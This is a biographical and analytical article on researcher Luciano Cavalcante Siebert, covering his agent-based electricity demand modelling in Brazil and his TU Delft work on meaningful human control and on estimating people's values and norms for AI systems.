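# Luciano Cavalcante Siebert: career from energy research in Brazil to TU Delft's Interactive Intelligence group

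## Education and energy research in Brazil, to 2019

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert is an engineer who trained in Brazil and became an assistant professor in the Interactive Intelligence group at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. He studies meaningful human control, the requirement that people, not computers, remain in control of a system's relevant actions and morally responsible for them. Without such control there can be a responsibility gap, in which an automated system causes harm and no person can properly bear the responsibility. In this field, a value is what a person considers important, such as fairness or wealth. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave in a given situation.

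Until 2019, Siebert worked mainly on electricity, particularly on how to plan a power grid without knowing what its customers will do.

### Degrees, Lactec and Eindhoven

His TU Delft staff profile, *Luciano Cavalcante Siebert*, lists a bachelor's degree in mechatronics (engineering that combines mechanics, electronics and computing) from the Pontifical Catholic University of Paraná (PUCPR), followed by a master's and a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Federal University of Paraná (UFPR) in Curitiba. The profile gives no years for the degrees, but Siebert defended his doctoral thesis, *Consumer behavior modeling for electrical energy systems* (2019), on 27 February 2019. Alexandre Rasi Aoki supervised the thesis and Germano Lambert-Torres co-supervised it.

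Siebert wrote his master's dissertation at UFPR in 2013. Its Portuguese title translates as "Demand response optimisation system for smart electricity grids". *An Agent-Based Approach for the Planning of Distribution Grids* (Cavalcante Siebert, Aoki and colleagues, 2020) mistakenly cites it as a "Ph.D. Thesis", but his only doctoral thesis is the one from 2019.

Demand response, the subject of that dissertation, uses prices or incentives to get electricity customers to change when or how much they consume. Under Brazil's "white tariff", for example, households that opt in pay more during the evening peak and less outside it. In 2012 Siebert, Aoki and two others presented a conference paper on managing demand with genetic algorithms, a search method that recombines the best solutions of each round to make the next. In 2018 he published a journal article, again with Aoki and Lambert-Torres,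 on choosing which customers a price-based programme should target.

He did some of this work at Lactec, a technology research institute in Curitiba. In a July 2019 interview, *Uncertainty for meaningful human control* (Diemel, 2019), he said he had started looking into human reasoning there while working on demand response programmes for the energy market, but he gave no years. He was certainly there in 2017, when *A Behavioral Economics Approach to Residential Electricity Consumption* (Siebert, Sbicca et al., 2017) listed Lactec and UFPR as affiliations for both him and Aoki. Underline's biography from his postdoctoral period, *Luciano Cavalcante Siebert*, lists eight years of research in robotics, machine learning and automation for power grids, which would put the start of that research in the early 2010s.

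During his doctorate he was also a guest researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. Neither biography gives the host's name or a date. Nikolaos Paterakis of Eindhoven's electrical engineering department, a co-author of the 2020 paper, is the obvious candidate for host, but co-authorship doesn't prove it.

### The grid as a complex system

Cavalcante Siebert's doctoral thesis begins by defining a complex system as one with many interacting parts whose collective behaviour is more than the sum of their individual behaviours. Some power systems span continents, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues attribute their complexity to interactions between different layers rather than to size. Generators, transformers and substations form one layer, communication and data systems form another, and the people who decide when to switch things on form a third. Solar panels, electric cars and home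 batteries add to the interactions, because customers who once only drew power can now also produce it, store it or delay using it.

Engineers model the physical side of energy systems in great detail but usually treat people much more simply, assuming that customers pursue their own interest consistently and optimally and that total demand grows linearly. To model people better, Siebert turned to behavioural economics, which studies how people decide when their information, attention and foresight are limited.

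It gives several reasons to doubt that price alone will change how a household uses energy. The electricity bill is often a small part of the budget, so changing habits hardly seems worth the trouble. Payment can even backfire, because people who have saved some energy may feel entitled to use more (the rebound effect), and a small reward can weaken the motivation of those who would have saved energy anyway. Decisions also depend on other people. Most individuals will contribute to a shared goal such as energy efficiency only if others do, and solar panels on a roof can win a neighbour's approval, while an efficient air conditioner may not because nobody notices it.

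This discussion includes values and social norms, two of the central terms of his later research. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe values as "abstract motivations" behind attitudes, opinions and actions, and warn that people often fail to act on the values they profess. The connection to his later research is limited, however. The paper came out in September 2020, when he was already at Delft, and it discusses values in its literature review but does not include them among the five factors that drive its simulation.

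### How the simulation works

The thesis and both papers use agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many simulated individuals, or agents, follow their own rules. The programmer gives each agent a starting state and a few simple rules, then runs the model in rounds. In every round, each agent reacts to its own circumstances, to conditions such as the price, and to the other agents it meets. The researcher finds total demand by adding up what the agents did, rather than by writing an equation for it.

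In the 2017 paper, Siebert and colleagues built such a model of household electricity use. Their simulated customers follow rules of thumb based on the price of electricity, their own satisfaction, their willingness to invest in new technology, their contact with other customers and the utility's marketing. The main finding was that the simulations helped explain, without detailed data on every aspect of human behaviour, how these factors affect one another. This suits utilities, which rarely have such data, but it also leaves little data with which to correct the model. The paper did not closely analyse the electrical side, a gap that Siebert and colleagues acknowledged three years later and set out to fill.

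The customers come in four categories:

| Category | Starting use (kWh a month) | Response to tariff changes | Investment in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 500–1,000 | None | When possible |
| Low income | 10–100 | Strong | None |
| Middle class | 100–500 | Moderate | Sometimes |
| Early adopters of technology | 100–1,000 | Moderate | Often |

Consumption rises at a fixed rate in every round to mimic economic growth and the spread of appliances. A higher tariff directly reduces consumption among low-income customers. Among middle-class customers and early adopters, it affects consumption through satisfaction, which drops as spending on energy rises. The tariff can include no surcharge or a surcharge at one of two levels, modelled on the "energy flags" that Brazil uses to pass on the current cost of generation. From time to time, the utility runs a programme that lowers a customer's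 consumption and raises their satisfaction.

Under the social rules, meeting an early adopter makes a customer more likely to invest in efficient equipment, unless the customer has a low income. After investing, the customer becomes less inclined to invest again, so a second purchase soon afterwards is unlikely. Contact with high-income customers makes low-income customers and early adopters less efficient. Middle-class customers save more after meeting low-income ones. High-income and low-income customers each respond to only one other group, while middle-class customers and early adopters respond to several groups, including their own.

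### What the 2020 paper found

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues placed these customers on a real feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood. The feeder came from a Brazilian distribution company, and Cavalcante Siebert had already used it in his master's dissertation. It runs at 13 kilovolts and serves 7,299 low-voltage customers through 78 transformers. The team used hourly load curves from a smart-meter pilot with 7,044 households to spread each customer's consumption over the day. They ran the model 300 times, for 1,000 rounds each, so that chance would not bias the results. According to the paper, Cavalcante Siebert and Aoki designed the experiments, and Cavalcante Siebert performed them.

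In the base case, each category makes up a quarter of the customers. In each of the four other scenarios, one category makes up 62.5% and the remaining three make up 12.5% each.

| Customers on the feeder | Lowest voltage (per unit) | Peak load over the run | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.965 | Rises | 0.811 |
| Mostly high income | 0.931 | Rises steeply | 0.964 |
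| Mostly low income | 0.979 | Rises more slowly | 0.930 |
| Mostly middle class | 0.975 | Falls, then roughly level | −0.805 |
| Mostly early adopters | 0.966 | Falls | 0.651 |

"Per unit" means as a fraction of the nominal voltage, so 0.965 on this feeder is about 12.5 kilovolts. Voltage drops along a line as customers draw current, and heavier loads cause larger drops. The lowest acceptable level in the study was 0.95. The mixed neighbourhood stays slightly above this limit, and the mostly low-income one stays above it by about twice as much. The mostly high-income neighbourhood falls below it, and by the last round 68.7% of the connection points on its feeder are under the limit.

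This determines whether a grid planner can leave a line alone or has to pay to reinforce it, for instance with thicker cables or with voltage regulators, which this feeder lacks. The wires and the number of customers are the same in every scenario. A planner who assumed an average mix of customers would approve the feeder for all of these neighbourhoods, although it would need reinforcement in one of them.

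However, part of the voltage gap has little to do with behaviour, because high-income customers start out using far more electricity. Peak load at the beginning of the run is about 7.5 megawatts when they dominate and about 3 megawatts when low-income customers do. A load survey would therefore reveal much of the difference without simulating customers' decisions.

The trends are better evidence for the paper's argument. The lowest voltages in the base case and the scenario dominated by early adopters are almost identical, at 0.965 and 0.966, but load is rising in the base case and falling in the other, largely because early adopters keep investing in efficient equipment. The base-case feeder is heading towards its limit, while the other is presumably moving away from it. In the middle-class scenario, load falls for roughly the first 300 rounds and then levels off, even rising slightly, so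 a planner who extended the early decline would overestimate the savings. R² measures how well a straight line describes the load, with 1 as a perfect fit, and the negative figure here means that the fitted line did worse than assuming the average throughout. Straight lines describe load well when customers rarely influence one another, but poorly when customers copy their neighbours and invest.

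The authors deliberately left the length of a round open but offered one interpretation, based on the 1.1% growth in Brazilian household electricity consumption from 2016 to 2017. If the base case grows at that rate, a round lasts just under a week and the whole run covers about eighteen and a half years, a sensible horizon for planning a grid. They matched the high-income scenario to the same 1.1% separately, which stretches its rounds to more than two weeks and somewhat obscures how much faster it grows. If its rounds were as long as the base case's, the mostly high-income feeder would grow by about 2.7% a year.

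Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that "minor changes in modeling human behavior" lead to considerable differences on the grid, but their scenarios don't quite show that. Raising one group from 25% to 62.5% of the customers is a large change, and it alters the mix of customers on the feeder without changing the behavioural rules. A direct test would hold the population fixed and slightly vary a rule, such as how strongly people copy one another. The results support the narrower but still useful claim that, given these rules, the mix of customers affects the direction and shape of demand as well as its level.

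The model's rules are assumptions. The feeder and load curves come from real measurements, but nobody had measured how often a middle-class household in Curitiba changes its habits after talking to a poorer one. The authors acknowledge that their categories, interaction patterns and price responses depend on context and that empirical studies could challenge them. They also put the model's source code online so that others can change the rules and rerun it.

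### A later return to demand response

Siebert returned to demand response at Delft. His TU Delft publication list includes a 2023 paper with Jasper van Tilburg and Jochen Cremer, *MARL-iDR*, on multi-agent reinforcement learning for incentive-based residential demand response. Incentive-based programmes reward customers for adjusting their consumption, whereas the price-based programmes in his 2018 article use the tariff to influence it. The technique also differs from his Brazilian work. In the 2017 and 2020 models, the researchers wrote the rules that each simulated customer follows. In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, and in the multi-agent version several agents learn at the same time.

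## Postdoctoral research at TU Delft's AiTech programme, from 2019

By July 2019, less than five months after defending his thesis, Siebert was a postdoctoral researcher at AiTech. TU Delft had launched this interdisciplinary programme in 2018 to turn the principle of meaningful human control into engineering practice.

### How AiTech worked

Professors Inald Lagendijk, from the computer science faculty, and Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology, shaped the programme. TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence* recounts that they went around the campus asking colleagues about the AI in their robots, drones, cars and decision software. The colleagues were enthusiastic, but most weren't entirely sure how the software worked or what an error in its input would do. Lagendijk complained that institutions kept writing codes of conduct while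 paying little attention to how engineers could comply with them.

AiTech hired eight postdocs for two years from four faculties: electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science; technology, policy and management; industrial design engineering; and mechanical engineering. Each postdoc divided their time between two faculties and a shared AiTech centre. The university's executive board and the faculties each paid half of the €2 million budget. Applicants proposed their own projects, but they had to say what human control meant in their case, find a way to quantify it and finish with a technical application. Lagendijk said he would be delighted with four or five examples in which researchers had defined control more clearly and built it into a technical system.

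Siebert was based in the Interactive Intelligence group, in the computer science faculty. The university's record of the programme's joint paper, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022), lists him in that group with Catholijn Jonker. He kept working with her afterwards.

### What he planned in 2019

His project concerned moral uncertainty, which arises when someone has to act without being sure which moral consideration should take priority. He gave Diemel the example of a lie that would save a life, though most people think lying is wrong. Siebert wanted machines to take this uncertainty into account when making decisions, which could sometimes lead them not to act. He planned to combine machine learning with the mental shortcuts people use in moral situations. He would use ethical theories as a check, since a machine that merely copied people could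 copy behaviour that harms society.

Another example came from the energy research that had first interested him in human reasoning. Someone may buy an electric car because it is sustainable or because it signals status, and an observer cannot tell which from the purchase alone. His first AiTech paper was about this difficulty of inferring motives from actions.

In the interview, he said that too much technology served profit and that, at the current rate of development, things might get out of control within another ten years. He also said that people could not hide behind "saying the AI told us to do something". He did not expect his own work to produce a definitive answer on meaningful human control within two years.

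Siebert described two lines of work to Diemel. One used the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment from economics. The other used data from the Moral Machine, an online platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare. He wanted to see whether the answers matched any ethical theory or differed by region.

The ultimatum game work appeared within a year, and TU Delft reported that he presented it on 9 May 2020 at a workshop held online because of the pandemic. Neither that paper nor the later joint paper uses the Moral Machine data. The ultimatum game project also became narrower. In 2019 he hoped that a system could learn to detect when people change their standards, but the published model keeps each player's values fixed and lets only their view of the norm change. He was now studying the machine's uncertainty about what a person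 values, which is a different problem from a person's uncertainty about what is right.

### Inferring values from offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands part of a sum of money and offers the rest to a responder. They split the money that way if the responder accepts, but neither gets anything if the responder refuses. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, but people have turned down offers as high as 40% of the total, so fairness and expectations evidently matter.

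In *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020), Cavalcante Siebert, Rijk Mercuur and colleagues simulated a game in which proposers divide a sum of 1,000. Mercuur, Virginia Dignum and Jonker had earlier modelled the game with agents driven by values and agents driven by norms. The new model combined values and norms in each player.

A proposer's values produce one candidate demand. It is never below 500, and it rises with the importance of wealth relative to fairness. The norm produces another, halfway between the lowest demand that the proposer has seen rejected and the highest they have seen accepted. A weight *w*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the proposer follows their own values:

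demand = *w* × value-based demand + (1 − *w*) × norm-based demand

Suppose responders have accepted a demand of 500 and rejected one of 700, so the norm is 600. Based on her values alone, Anna would demand 800, but she gives the norm equal weight, so she demands 0.5 × 800 + 0.5 × 600 = 700. Ben ignores the norm and demands 700 based on his values alone, so an observer cannot tell them apart. The difference would matter if a machine were bargaining on Anna's behalf, because she would want to demand 650 if the norm fell to 500, while Ben would still demand 700.

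To estimate a proposer's preferences, the team's program tried 19,392 combinations of values and weights and kept those that best fitted the observed demands. With four rounds or fewer, an average of 69.2 combinations led to the same demand. The share of cases with a single best combination rose with more rounds but levelled off at about 60%.

The team then tried two ways of breaking the ties. In both, the program played the responder in a side game. With the exploration method, the program takes the proposer's next demand and accepts or rejects it to widen the range of norms on record. In the example, the program would accept the next demand of 700, raising the norm to 700. Anna would then demand 750 and Ben 700. With the counterfactual method, the program collects the demand the proposer would make if an earlier reply had been reversed. It picks the round whose reversal would produce the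 norm furthest from those already seen.

| After ten observed rounds | Cases with a single best estimate | Average number of extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 57.4% | None |
| Exploration | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Counterfactual questions | 83.5% | 1.8 |

Counterfactual questions achieve nearly as much as exploration, and far fewer are needed. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that a real person might struggle to imagine a past round differently and recall what seemed normal at the time. They prefer exploration when the number of questions doesn't matter. When they let the program set the norm directly to any level, it reached a single answer in 97% of cases, so most of the remaining ambiguity seems to come from seeing too narrow a range of norms.

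In all three rows of the table, the typical error in reproducing a demand was below 0.1 on a scale of 1,000. A system can therefore predict someone's actions almost perfectly and still be wrong about the reasons for them.

This negative result is the strongest part of the paper because ambiguity remained even under such favourable conditions. The program had the exact formula behind each demand, which is not known for real people, and only two values and one norm to consider.

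The case for the two remedies is weaker. The team tested them only on simulated players, who answer hypothetical questions with perfect consistency. These players were calibrated on 5,950 human demands and replies, and their average first-round demand was close to the human one (558 against 562), but by the tenth round the gap had widened (647 against 584). This matters because both remedies depend on how players respond to a changing norm. The team acknowledges that it did not test the remedies with people and that it assumed stable values.

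### Tracking and tracing

AiTech's joint paper addresses the wider question of what a whole system, including the people around it, needs for humans to stay in control. Siebert shares first authorship with Maria Luce Lupetti, Evgeni Aizenberg, Niek Beckers and Arkady Zgonnikov, and the paper has thirteen authors in total. It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2022.

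Van den Hoven co-wrote the joint paper, as he did the 2020 paper, and supplied much of the philosophy. The term "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, where people agreed that humans should keep control but not on what made control meaningful. In 2018 van den Hoven and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from an existing theory of moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio commented on a draft of the joint paper but did not co-write it.

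The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to properly understand, both morally and technically, what it can do and what effects it may have. Someone supervising an automated car without knowing the traffic rules would not meet this requirement.

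An engineer can't build directly from this, because it doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant or how a machine would recognise one. The researchers started from the result they wanted and the two conditions, brainstormed what might connect them, and sorted the ideas into four properties.

### The four properties, applied to hiring

One of the paper's two cases is an automated job interview. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and software scores them on facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software selects who goes through. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation. The employer hopes to save staff time and increase diversity, although the software's model of a good candidate comes from the existing workforce.

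Cavalcante Siebert and his co-authors first ask for an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car engineers already specify an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which an automated system can function. The researchers extend this from what a system can do to what it ought to do. A hammer, for example, can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use. For the hiring software, designers would have to write down moral reasons, such as the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves, and then build limits that respect those reasons. The researchers concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and they are hard to measure. They leave it to humans to decide when a system should depart from these limits, or whether to use it at all.

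The people and the software also need compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities. In hiring, these representations need to agree on what "competence" means. Teamwork and creativity mean different things in different jobs, so the software may reward something that neither the employer nor the applicant has in mind. This property is the closest to Siebert's 2020 work. One candidate technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals behind observed behaviour and expresses them as a reward function for a machine to pursue. The authors doubt that it is enough alone, because people's planning systematically departs from the rationality it assumes.

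People must also have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. This requirement draws on a rule from research on human-machine systems that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the final say but simply approves the software's list has authority but little control. An applicant who gets no feedback has little ability to correct a false impression.

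Finally, what the software does must be explicitly linked to what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if software carries it out. Investigators should also be able to find the human decisions that led to an outcome readily, so organisations have to record them. This is difficult when developers, managers and several pieces of software all contribute. The paper acknowledges that this requirement may demand more than the original tracing condition did, but argues that nobody could otherwise inspect whether a system meets that condition.

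Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree. In their view, a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but they leave open how much of each is enough. Control does not guarantee good conduct either, because people can knowingly design and run a system unethically.

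The paper offers only arguments for its claim that all four are necessary, since the authors didn't build or test anything. It partly fulfils Lagendijk's hope, because it defines human control more clearly but doesn't build it into a technical system.

### How later researchers received it

According to TU Delft's *Project 6*, Herman Veluwenkamp, a co-author of the joint paper, and Stefan Buijsman continued the work at Delft by studying what users need to know to recognise when they should intervene.

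*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), which Siebert and Zgonnikov co-wrote, turned the properties into statements that 24 drivers rated after using a partly automated car in a simulator. The statement "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", for instance, represents ability and authority. None of the statements covers the moral design domain, which a driver could hardly judge while driving. The explicit links between human and machine actions are measured only by whether drivers felt responsible, and someone can feel responsible without any record that would let others trace a decision.

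Calvert (2025), another Delft researcher, takes a less favourable view of the field. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, he writes that a general approach to applying the concept has "not sufficiently been made" and that interpretations are diverging. The four properties in the joint paper were an attempt at such an approach, but he does not cite that paper, so his criticism is not a judgement on them.

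Calvert's alternative has nine principles and a map of everyone who can influence a system, from the user through designers and trainers to regulators and society. He gives more attention than the joint paper does to backup safeguards and to updating systems and retraining users after deployment. He says less about how to specify the moral reasons a system should follow, and acknowledges that his framework captures tracking less easily than tracing. The two approaches are compatible because his map helps locate the people who have control, and the four properties help judge whether their control is adequate. However, researchers at one university produced two separate lists from the same two conditions within four years, which lends some support to his complaint about divergence.

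The closest thing to a reply is the 2026 driving study, which Calvert also co-wrote. George and colleagues present the four properties and his framework as two ways of putting tracking and tracing into practice. They don't choose between them, although they base their questions on the properties.

Philosophers have questioned the two conditions themselves. In *Reasons for meaningful human control*, Veluwenkamp argued that for tracking to help settle who is responsible, the theory must treat moral reasons as relative to the person who has them, as a parent has special reasons to care for their own child. That would put the theory in conflict with many versions of consequentialism, on which everyone has the same moral reasons to bring about the best outcome. He offers three ways for the theory's defenders to respond.

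Kozlovski raised a more practical problem in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025). Sometimes the relevant reasons don't single out one best action, which causes trouble for both tracking and tracing. The hiring software could easily have to choose between a candidate who would add to the company's diversity and one with more experience. If the reasons favour neither, the software isn't following them when it picks one. The joint paper had already acknowledged that moral boundaries would stay blurred and said that people should make the difficult calls, but leaving the choice to a person doesn't give that person any further reason to prefer either candidate.

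## Assistant professor in the Interactive Intelligence group, and work with Catholijn Jonker

Siebert became an assistant professor in the group where he had been a postdoc, but the public record doesn't date the appointment. He was still a postdoc when he presented his ultimatum game paper in May 2020, according to Underline's biography for the talk, and the TU Delft profile that lists him as an assistant professor is undated. The two-year term of the AiTech posts makes 2021 a plausible year, but this is an inference. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives a Delft address for him in September 2025, but no dated source confirms that he still held the post in late 2026.

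His profile lists four aims: to find out people's values and norms and align AI with them, to build ethical principles into AI, to approach human control and responsibility through the interaction between people and machines, and to take account of norms as they emerge in society. He combines machine learning with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and concepts. Most of his research with Catholijn Jonker is on the first aim.

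### Jonker, the group and the Digital Ethics Centre

Jonker is full professor of Interactive Intelligence at Delft and leads the group. According to Buzzsprout's *Catholijn Jonker*, she is a computer scientist with a doctorate from Utrecht and was professor of artificial intelligence and cognitive science at Radboud University before Delft. She works on negotiation, teamwork and AI that takes account of human values, and won a €1.5 million grant for the Pocket Negotiator, a program that helps people negotiate.

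TU Delft's *Current Group Members*, also undated, lists Siebert among nine staff members. Another is Pradeep Murukannaiah, a co-author of most of the research on values described below. It lists Enrico Liscio, who led much of that research, as a postdoc. The dblp computer science bibliography has ten works by Siebert and Jonker from 2020 to 2025, counting a preprint and its final version as one.

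Siebert and Jonker also work together at Delft's Digital Ethics Centre, where Jeroen van den Hoven is scientific director and Jonker is co-director. TU Delft's *Our Team* lists Siebert in the core research team and gives his subjects as meaningful human control, value alignment and machine learning. It also lists him among the affiliated researchers, so his exact status there is a little unclear.

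### The Hybrid Intelligence consortium

Much of this research falls under hybrid intelligence, the combination of human and machine intelligence, meant to extend human abilities instead of replacing them. Since 2019 it has also been the name of a large Dutch research programme. The Dutch Research Council is funding the programme for ten years, with 19 million euros according to Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019), or "nearly EUR 20 million" according to the University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019).

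Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam was the main applicant. The other partners are the University of Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht, and Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021. The partners want to build systems that cooperate with people, adapt to changing circumstances, act responsibly and explain what they do. Jonker took part from the start. Leiden, where she is also a professor, named her as one of its two researchers on the project, and Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* lists her as its contact.

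Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge part funding from the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, which connects their project with the consortium, but neither that acknowledgement nor the universities' announcements show that Siebert was formally a member. He has published a series of works with Jonker on the consortium's subject.

### Finding the values that matter in one context

Before a system can respect people's values, someone has to decide which values to consider. Psychologists have lists of general values, such as security and self-direction, meant to apply across cultures and situations. In *Axies*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) argue that practical decisions need a more specific list. For instance, privacy matters when people share information on social media, while physical health probably doesn't. The meaning of a value can also change with the situation. On social media,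 privacy may mean control over who collects and passes on one's data.

Axies, named after the Greek word for values, is a method in which a small group of people uses language software to draw up such a list from a large collection of opinions. Siebert and Jonker are co-authors. The team took the opinions from participatory value evaluations, online consultations in which citizens choose among policy options and can explain their choices. One collection, on relaxing Covid-19 measures, had 59,461 opinions, and another, on sustainable energy, had 3,221.

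Nobody can read 59,461 opinions closely, so the software selects which ones to show. It turns each opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lie close together. It then picks the opinion farthest from those the group has already seen and from the values the reader has noted. Each reader, working alone, infers the value behind the opinion and records a name and keywords for it. One citizen wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again because "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". The Covid list includes mental health, with loneliness among its keywords. A reader stops when new opinions no longer change the list.

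The readers then meet to combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they merge the pair, reword it or leave it unchanged. Finally, they write a goal for each value that explains what holding it means in that context.

Six people, in two groups of three, produced a list for each of the two subjects. Two policy experts and 52 online workers assessed the results. Liscio and colleagues found the values specific to their context, understandable, and consistent between the groups. The 2022 follow-up by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, *What values should an agent align with?*, added a comparison with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's general values and raised the number of online workers to 72. The Axies values were more specific to the context than Schwartz's and better suited to labelling opinions.

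The comparison supports using a specific list for a specific policy, although someone has to make a new list for each context. The evidence that the result doesn't depend on who applies the method is weaker, because there were only two groups and therefore only one pair of lists to compare for each subject.

### Estimating what each citizen values most

In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022), Siebert, Liscio, Jonker, van den Hoven and three others studied how to estimate the order of importance that a person gives to competing values. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues extended this work in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), to which Liscio and Siebert contributed equally. The final version appeared in a journal in 2025.

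Unlike the players in Siebert's ultimatum game paper, the people in this study also explain themselves in words.

The data came from a consultation in April and May 2020 for Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that wanted citizens to help shape its energy policy. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options. Of these, 876 gave at least one written reason, for a total of 3,229. Four annotators had already labelled the reasons with 18 values, and the researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

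To turn points into value scores, they linked a value to an option if at least 20 reasons for that option, across all participants, mentioned the value. A person's score for a value is the sum of the points that person gave to the options linked to it. The simplest estimate of someone's preferences ranks the values by these scores. Another ignores the points and counts how often the person's reasons mention each value.

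The two estimates can conflict. Suppose a participant gives 60 points to the option in which the municipality takes the lead and 40 to large-scale energy generation in a few places. The table links all five values to the first option but only cost-effectiveness and nature to the second, so those two both score 100 and the other three score 60. Yet her only written reason, given for the first option, is that somebody has to take charge. This reflects leadership, one of the values that score 60.

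Liscio and colleagues give priority to the participant's stated reason. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value really guided her choice, it should appear in her explanation. Their rule therefore assumes that the general table was wrong about this participant. For the first option, the rule removes the values that outranked leadership, and each of them loses 60 points.

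| Value | Score from choices | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

A second rule breaks ties in favour of values that the person mentioned, so leadership comes first. That seems right, but cooperation and self-determination now outrank cost-effectiveness and nature, which is odd because she mentioned none of the four. This happens because the rule takes points only from unmentioned values that ranked above leadership.

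A third rule deals with conflicts between reasons. If someone supports one option because they value leadership and another because they value self-determination, the rule removes each value from the option for which the person didn't mention it. The full method applies this rule first, then the correction, then the tie-breaker.

To test the estimates, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed with each other, the full method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the ranking from choices alone did.

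That figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline was weak. The table linked cost-effectiveness to all six options, so the ranking from choices put it first, or tied for first, for every participant. Counting the values in people's written reasons worked almost as well as the full method, so most of the gain came from using those reasons and little from the rules for combining them with choices.

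The standard of comparison was also shaky. The two evaluators judged 269 of the same pairs and agreed on only 122 (45%). The participants could have resolved the disagreements, but nobody asked them. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend consulting participants in future.

Their extension was a plan for doing so. A conflict may mean that the software mislabeled a reason, or that the person's choice and explanation really don't fit together. The person can correct the label in the first case, and reconsider the choice or explain it further in the second. Since a municipality can't question everyone, the program would first question the people whose two rankings differ most, then use their corrections to improve how it labels everyone else's reasons.

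The researchers simulated this with the existing labels. They trained a Dutch language model on the reasons of 10% of the available participants, then added 39 participants in each round. The strategy did no better than picking people at random. One explanation is that it favoured people who had written very little. They gave so few reasons that most values tied, which put the ranking based on their reasons far from the one based on their choices, even without any interesting conflict between the two.

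### When readers disagree about a value

When evaluators disagree about which values a text expresses, researchers who train software to recognise values usually settle on one label as correct, by majority vote or discussion. Homayounirad and colleagues, again including Siebert and Jonker, treat the disagreement as information. For example, one argument in their data is that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas to the fore. One reader might see a concern for equal opportunities in it, and another a concern for achievement and personal security.

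They tried to predict which arguments would divide readers. From a public collection of 9,324 arguments, they used eight common values and the four annotators whose work overlapped most. An argument counted as subjective for a value if the four did not all agree. They used some models to predict each annotator's labels, which they then compared, and trained others to predict disagreement directly.

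| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Predicting each annotator (best result) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Predicting disagreement, BERT | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Predicting disagreement, Llama | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of flagged arguments that divided the annotators, recall is the share of divisive arguments that the model found, and the F1 score combines the two. BERT is an older, smaller language model, and the Llama model has 8 billion parameters. Predicting disagreement directly worked far better than imitating the individual annotators, which did worse than chance. The training data may account for part of the gap, because the researchers balanced the two classes for the direct models by paraphrasing examples of the rarer one, which they couldn't do for the others.

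A moderator of a public debate could use such a model to spot statements that need a follow-up question. But it can't distinguish a real difference of interpretation from a careless label, and one careless annotator out of four is enough to make an argument count as subjective. Homayounirad and colleagues recognise this problem. They also note that all the annotators had a Western background, and advise anyone using the method in a real debate to retrain the model with annotators who represent the participants.

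### Reflecting with a machine, and contesting it

In these studies, software estimates what people value. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) ask how a person and a machine could examine a value together while making a decision. They start from a tension between two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. To track human reasons, a system has to adapt as circumstances change. But if it adapts on its own, the people responsible may no longer understand it, and the tracing condition is not met. They conclude that people must take part in the adaptation.

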